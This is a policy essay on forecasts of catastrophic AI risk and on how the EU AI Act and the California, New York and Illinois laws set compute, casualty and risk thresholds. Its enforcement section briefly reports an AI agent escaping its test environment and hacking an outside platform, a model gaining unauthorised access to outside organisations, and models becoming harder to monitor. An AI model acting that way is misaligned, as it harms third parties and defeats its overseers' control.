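By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

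Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Individual forecasters typically did no better than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those assumptions did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen.

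The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so the AI results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. Faster progress would also explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked both groups to suppose that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

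The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer, and that the superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much as the experts had.

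In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's forecast of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. For the period up to 2030, the forecasts were 0.08% and 1% respectively. Experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage.

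The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a prediction of when a government *will* decide that a model is too dangerous, which may be long before or after it should. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

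### Forecasting AI-assisted epidemics

Forecasts about epidemics are somewhat less speculative than forecasts about extinction, because epidemics have happened before. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

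Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that AI had by then added 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

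They also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

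The 1.5% estimate may not apply now that o3 has passed the virology test. An expert who expected the test to be very hard may have imagined that any AI able to pass it would be highly capable in other ways too. But o3 passed years earlier than expected, and one possible explanation is that the test was easier than it looked.

A later survey supports this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues analysed. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions about who forecasts best. When 65 of the forecasters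 answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help beginners do that work. A company that used the test as its capability threshold would have had to act in 2025, while one that waited for evidence that AI clearly improved beginners' laboratory work would still have been waiting.

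### The p(doom) dispute of September 2026

Among researchers, a person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* quotes Hubinger as writing that "AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade.

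Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These figures measure different things, since things could go very badly without anyone dying. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI scientist Yann LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who gives a figure is "just making a wild guess".

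Many people treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a marketing trick because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. A high estimate can help a company by making its product seem powerful, but it can also invite regulation and alarm investors. We can therefore infer little from the company's interest about whether Hubinger was sincere or right.

Axios compared the warning to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why the post caused such alarm. Hubinger had given an estimate without a limit, but readers already had one in mind from aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and 10% was far above it. The comparison is partly unfair, because an aircraft maker would base its estimate on tests and crash records, whereas a researcher may say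 "10%" to express great uncertainty. It also understates the problem, because passengers can decline to board but the public cannot opt out of the risk from AI.

Some of those who took the warning seriously wanted to avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban, like the Delaney Clause, would make that decision unnecessary.

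### Who should choose a limit

Koessler and colleagues make the most detailed case for stating how much AI risk is too much, but they do not propose a number. Setting one would require deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. A developer collects much of the profit from a risky model, while most of the risk falls on outsiders who have some say over a government but hardly any over the developer.

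Their method derives capability thresholds from a limit on risk, and *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how this might work. The report considers an AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. It concludes that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to this risk, and the added risk grew in proportion to the number of capable graduates, the capability threshold would be an extra 1.2% of graduates. Biologists and forecasters could dispute every step of this calculation except the 0.1-point limit, which is a decision about how much risk the public should have to bear.

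A limit need not stop a project automatically. In the British nuclear industry, an operator whose risk lies between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit might require a company to run more tests or notify a regulator that can veto the project. While risk estimates remain so unreliable, they want the limits to inform decisions without determining them.

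The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate what he calls the "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. This would be another estimate, unlike the figure attributed to Arthur Compton, which was a limit on acceptable risk.

Experts agree more about who should not set the limits than about what the limits should be. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. The statement that governments alone should set them scored −0.42. The experts mostly wanted several groups to share the decision, and they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can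 influence it (1.54).

The experts did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. Basing risk thresholds on people's preferences got less support than basing them on expert opinion or a cost-benefit analysis. This is in some tension with the case for public authority, although a government could consult experts on the estimate and the public on the limit. Experts from private companies were also less supportive than others of the method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. On average they slightly disagreed with it (−0.08), while the others agreed (0.70).

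Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they were. Some respondents doubted that thresholds were a good idea. In a public consultation held alongside the survey, one participant objected to limits on risk because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### Comparing 0.38% with one in a million

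The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction through AI is 3,800 times the one-in-a-million lifetime risk at which the FDA stopped worrying about a carcinogen in meat. The periods are similar, since the tournament's forecasts covered about 78 years. But the FDA's figure is a cautious upper bound for a single chemical, while the superforecasters' is a median guess about a whole technology. The FDA was also choosing a level at which to stop looking. A risk so far above that level is too large to ignore, but it might still be worth taking for a large enough benefit.

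The FDA's limit also applies to each person separately, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. For a population of eight billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

The table gives every figure as a chance per year, which makes the estimates easier to compare with limits from other fields. It spreads each long-run estimate evenly over its period, although few forecasters expect the risk from AI to stay constant.

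| Figure | What it is | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction within a decade | Estimate | Over 1 in 95 |
| Tournament's AI experts: extinction by 2100 | Estimate | 1 in 2,600 |
| UK nuclear rules: unacceptable above this | Limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tournament's superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Estimate | 1 in 20,000 |
| UK nuclear rules: broadly acceptable below this | Limit | 1 in 1 million |
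| FDA: residue in meat | Limit | About 1 in 80 million |
| Kent: global catastrophe | Limit | Far below 1 in 1 million billion |

The AI experts' estimate would be unacceptable under the British nuclear rules, while the superforecasters' estimate would fall in the middle range, where the operator may continue but must keep reducing the risk. The British rules are a generous standard for AI because they limit the risk that one plant poses to an individual, and most people would survive even a terrible nuclear accident. By Kent's standard, even the superforecasters' estimate is at least 50 billion times too high.

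The three estimates in the table differ by a factor of about 200, and the limits differ by a factor of at least 100 billion. The choice of limit could therefore matter far more than the choice of estimate, though most public argument is about the estimates.

### Are the numbers too soft to act on?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to justify restricting anyone. Some forecasters have had similar doubts. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" about such risks, because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock still helped run the tournament, partly to improve the methods.

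The usual reply, which is correct, is that every policy assumes some probability of catastrophe. A government that lets companies build ever more powerful models acts as if the risk were small enough to accept, whether or not an official writes down a number. Doing nothing therefore needs a justification too, but this doesn't make any particular estimate better.

The softness of these estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and a government considers it worth the cost if it removes at least a 0.01% chance. The safeguard is then worthwhile for anyone whose estimate is at least 0.02%. The superforecasters at 0.38% and the AI experts at 3% should both support it, so the government does not need to know which group is right. But if the safeguard were so expensive that it had to remove at least a 1%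 chance, it would be worthwhile only for people whose estimate was at least 2%, which includes the experts but not the superforecasters.

Quite poor estimates can therefore justify cheap measures, such as testing models and reporting accidents. Justifying a stop to development requires either much better estimates or a very strict limit on acceptable risk. Even the case for cheap measures would not persuade everyone, since some of the tournament's forecasters put the risk at one in a million or less.

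Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy, which the calculation doesn't fully address. A developer may reasonably ask why somebody else's guess should stop a lawful business, and people outside the company can ask why they should bear a risk of death because its managers guess that the risk is low. Better forecasts might narrow this disagreement without ending it, because the two sides also disagree about which of them has to justify its position to the other.

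## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold in law and risk limits left to companies

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone. In the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, legislators set a compute threshold that determines which models face the strictest duties. The companies that make those models decide how much risk is acceptable.

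### How negotiators arrived at 10<sup>25</sup>

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 to regulate AI by its use, with strict rules for systems that screen job applicants, for example. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, did not fit this plan because the model behind it could be used for many purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose safety duties on the developers of every "foundation model", a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, partly to protect European start-ups. Under the eventual compromise, developers of all "general-purpose" models have fairly light duties, mostly to document how the models work, and developers of the few models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter ones.

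Negotiators needed a way to pick out those few. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that training compute entered the talks late, and that the figures under discussion ran from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations. The highest figure had appeared in a research paper that July, as an example of how much training compute might give a model dangerous abilities. In December the negotiators settled on 10<sup>25</sup>.

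Officials explained the choice to journalists a few days later. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that they wanted the threshold to capture the most advanced models of the time, but that the negotiators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini exceeded it. Companies would have to assess this themselves, and an official quoted in Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* said they were "best placed to make this assessment". The legal scholar Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high and thought that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it.

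The compute threshold was therefore a rough description of the leading models of 2023, and nobody had derived it from an estimate of harm. The Act also uses the leading models to define systemic risk. A model poses such a risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The most advanced model would therefore qualify even if it were harmless, and a dangerous model could stop qualifying once its rivals overtook it.

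### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows the size of a model and how much data it learned from can estimate its training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 3.6 times the threshold. With the same amount of data, a model could have up to 111 billion parameters and stay below the threshold.

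Few organisations can afford to train a model that crosses the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros.

The rule covers only the main training run, but *Recital 111* of the Act also counts any other computation meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning it or generating artificial data to train it on. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that let companies choose how to estimate the total, as long as the result is accurate to within 30%. If a company reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold.

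The guidelines also set a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is "general-purpose". *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, gives the draft figure as 10<sup>22</sup>. The Commission raised this to 10<sup>23</sup> in the final version, which spared many smaller developers.

Many companies adapt a model that somebody else has trained, and the Commission had to decide when the result counts as a new model with a new provider. For systemic-risk models, it first proposed a fixed compute threshold, which the law firm Pinsent Masons gives as a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The final guidelines set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a company would become responsible for a new model only if it used more than 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to modify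 it, nearly four times the draft figure. Very few companies that adapt a model use that much. Yet a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the size of a modification is a poor guide to the danger it adds.

The European Commission's guidelines are not binding. Its *General FAQ* on them states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

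### How a provider can contest the presumption

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It usually knows before training begins, because it has to reserve the computers. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on what the model can do. If a training run went badly, for instance, the company might show that the model scores far below the leading ones on standard tests. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its classification.

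A company whose model exceeds the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold bears the burden of proof, as makers of food additives did under the 1958 law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it then bears the burden itself and must consider the model's test results, number of users and other criteria. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models it has missed. Kutterer suggests that the negotiators may have let companies contest the classification because so little was known about which risks were specific to highly capable models.

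### Compute as a measure of danger

The efficiency gains that weaken compute thresholds were plain by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little.

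Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is another way to save compute. Suppose a company uses its 400-billion-parameter model to teach a 30-billion-parameter one, again on 15 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes only 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but it may gain much of the large one's ability. The Commission's guidelines partly address this because, as Technology's Legal Edge notes, the company must also count the compute that went into the large model, which brings the total to about 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The rule is harder to apply when the large model belongs to a competitor, whose compute the small model's developer may not know.

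The third difficulty is extra computation at the time of use. Many recent models reason before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters might have been trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. If the model reasons for a million tokens, it does a thousand times as much work and may solve problems it could not solve before, but the total counted under the Act stays at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason, does count toward the threshold, but LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists it with efficiency and distillation among the developments that undermine compute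 thresholds.

Kutterer predicted in early 2024 that a threshold of this kind would become outdated. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in December 2023 would take an eighth of that by December 2026, and a threshold meant to catch that ability would need to fall. But the leading companies have moved on to much larger training runs, so a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models would need to rise. No single figure can serve both purposes. The Act's definition of systemic risk favors the second, though the public has more reason to care about the first.

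*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists measures a regulator could use instead of compute, including test results, revenue and the number of users, but none of these is known until the model exists. Tests are also expensive to run well, and people disagree about what they measure.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter, and the Act mostly uses it that way. A company whose model crosses the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold may still release it, but must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company has lost some time and money, probably not much compared with the cost of training. I see no similar reason to be reassured about models below the threshold.

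 The filter misses them unless the Commission or its scientists notice them, and by then the developer may have released the model.

### Pressure to raise the figure

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a "delegated act" that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Recital 111 describes the figure as "initial", and the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

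Governments soon asked it to do so. In January 2025 France wanted a new threshold by that August, when the duties would begin to apply, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, also supported a revision. One submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objected that the threshold would catch too many models, whereas Hacker had objected in 2023 that it caught too few. The submission recommended 10<sup>26</sup>, the figure that some US laws use, which would exempt the 400-billion-parameter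 model in the example above.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission gave low priority in the same note to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which might have helped officials judge models by something other than compute. In April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it within months. The Commission had not announced a new figure by early December 2026.

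### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. That question was left to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The drafters had no power to change the compute threshold.

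A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a safety framework that describes how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define "systemic risk tiers" for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and the company may add estimates of risk. It must justify its claim that using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

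The drafts were more explicit about where a company should stop. The first, in November 2024, called for a tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The final text instead calls for at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company can satisfy this with a tier that only triggers better security, so it need not identify any ability that would make a model too dangerous to release. For risks outside the four categories, such as threats to fundamental rights, a company may use other criteria, which need not be measurable, if tiers are unsuitable.

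A "measurable" tier also doesn't limit how much risk a company may accept. Suppose a company defines a biological tier as answering half of a set of expert virology questions correctly. Anyone with the questions can check whether a model has reached it. But two companies could use this tier and respond to it differently. One might refuse to release any model that reaches it, while the other might release the model with a filter on dangerous requests and consider the remaining risk acceptable. The first might be tolerating a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic and the second a 1 in 100 chance, and neither would have to publish the number or even calculate it.

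There are decent reasons to let companies set their own risk limits. They know their models best, and forecasters' estimates of AI-assisted epidemics have already proved unreliable. A single limit would also force the Commission to declare how many expected deaths it would accept. But Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimacy to make this decision, and the Code leaves it to the companies, which have the most to gain from a lenient limit.

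The Code is meant to limit this conflict of interest inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the relevant commitment, which requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. Typically, the executives who run the company own the risk, a board committee oversees them, and internal auditors check the work. The people responsible must also have enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements make it harder for one enthusiastic executive to approve a model alone, though everyone involved may still depend on the company's success.

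More than two dozen companies had signed the code of practice by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its measures are adequate. Signing does not prove compliance, though the Commission may take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

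### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU. Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies received requests, some about copyright rather than safety.

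Two incidents that summer made the safety questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The AI Office questioned both companies about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

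Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, and its wording offers support for both views. In general, it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. But the Commission notes in its questions and answers that companies with systemic-risk models must also assess risks that arise from developing them. If the testing exemption covers such incidents, a model could do serious damage before the EU's strictest rules applied to it.

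In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had announced no fines, restrictions or recalls.

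These questions are about what companies did. The Commission has not publicly challenged any company's view of how much risk is acceptable, and doing so would be hard. The Code requires "appropriate" criteria, so officials could argue that a company's criteria are too lax, but they have no official limit to compare them with.

They also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures and safety test results. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began.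 That is about one for each company that received a request in August.

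## US law: fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have defined an AI risk as "catastrophic" if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The EU's AI Act sets no such figure for "systemic" risk. An earlier version of the US threshold, in a 2024 California bill, would have helped determine which models a company could release, but in the laws that passed it mainly determines which dangers a company must write about.

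### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. An early version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, concerned models with a "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though the bill didn't specify a number of casualties. It also had one if it could enable $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or do that much damage through crimes it committed on its own. The harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model, so the test was one of marginal risk.

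The version that reached the governor barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling harm on this scale. If a model did cause harm, the company could have to pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The compute figure almost certainly came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 used the same phrase and the order's technical description of a computing cluster, including the network speed. President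 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since written the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold into law.

The cost condition would have weakened the compute threshold as computing prices fell. At a price of one dollar for every 10<sup>18</sup> operations, training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, a company could use up to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before the bill applied. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million figure.

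Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, reprints much of the veto message. Newsom objected to choosing models by their size and cost, not to the $500 million figure. He thought that choosing models this way could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence.

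Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk, measured against older tools such as search engines. They also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, since a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek had done. Wiener's next bill kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold anyway, and soon added one for the developer's revenue.

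### From 100 people to 50

That bill, SB 53, originally defined a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* of July 2025 explained that this "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason to choose a large number, but not 100 in particular.

By September the casualty threshold had fallen to 50 people, which made the bill stricter. The committee's September analysis gives no reason for this change, though it lists more than a dozen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The other main changes loosened the bill. Wiener dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold, which the July committee had added at $100 million to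 spare start-ups, rose to $500 million.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Citing the governor's experts and the example of DeepSeek, they argued that the state should regulate risky models regardless of who made them. Raising the revenue threshold had addressed a complaint about the burden on companies, but it made this problem worse by exempting more developers regardless of how risky their models were.

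Anthropic supported the bill, writing that its requirements would formalise practices that Anthropic and many competitors already followed, and that companies might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Both points are plausible, though they also mean that the law would put little burden on Anthropic.

The casualty and dollar halves of the threshold are roughly consistent. US transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 50 deaths is worth about $650 million and preventing 100 is worth about $1.3 billion. The comparison is inexact because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death.

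New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. In the text published by the New York State Senate, "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The compute and cost conditions matched SB 1047's, except that the bill also covered a model distilled from a larger one at a cost of more than $5 million. The bill revived the strongest part of SB 1047. Companies could not deploy a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

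Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The rewritten law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the first text with rules on transparency and reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the new version uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and exempts academic institutions. Hochul presented it as a common benchmark for the two states. A requirement for independent audits had also disappeared, after months of negotiations that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as having "heavy industry influence".

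Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely mirroring the other two. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it in the Daily Herald to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel. That comparison supports having a rule, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold, which Illinois copied from California.

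Every version in the table applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. "People" means people killed or seriously injured.

| Version | Harm threshold | Cost or revenue threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties from certain weapons, or $500 million | Training cost over $100 million | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
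| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | None, until the committee added revenue over $100 million | Not yet specified |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, June 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Training cost over $100 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
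| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, 2026 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | $1 million, then $3 million |

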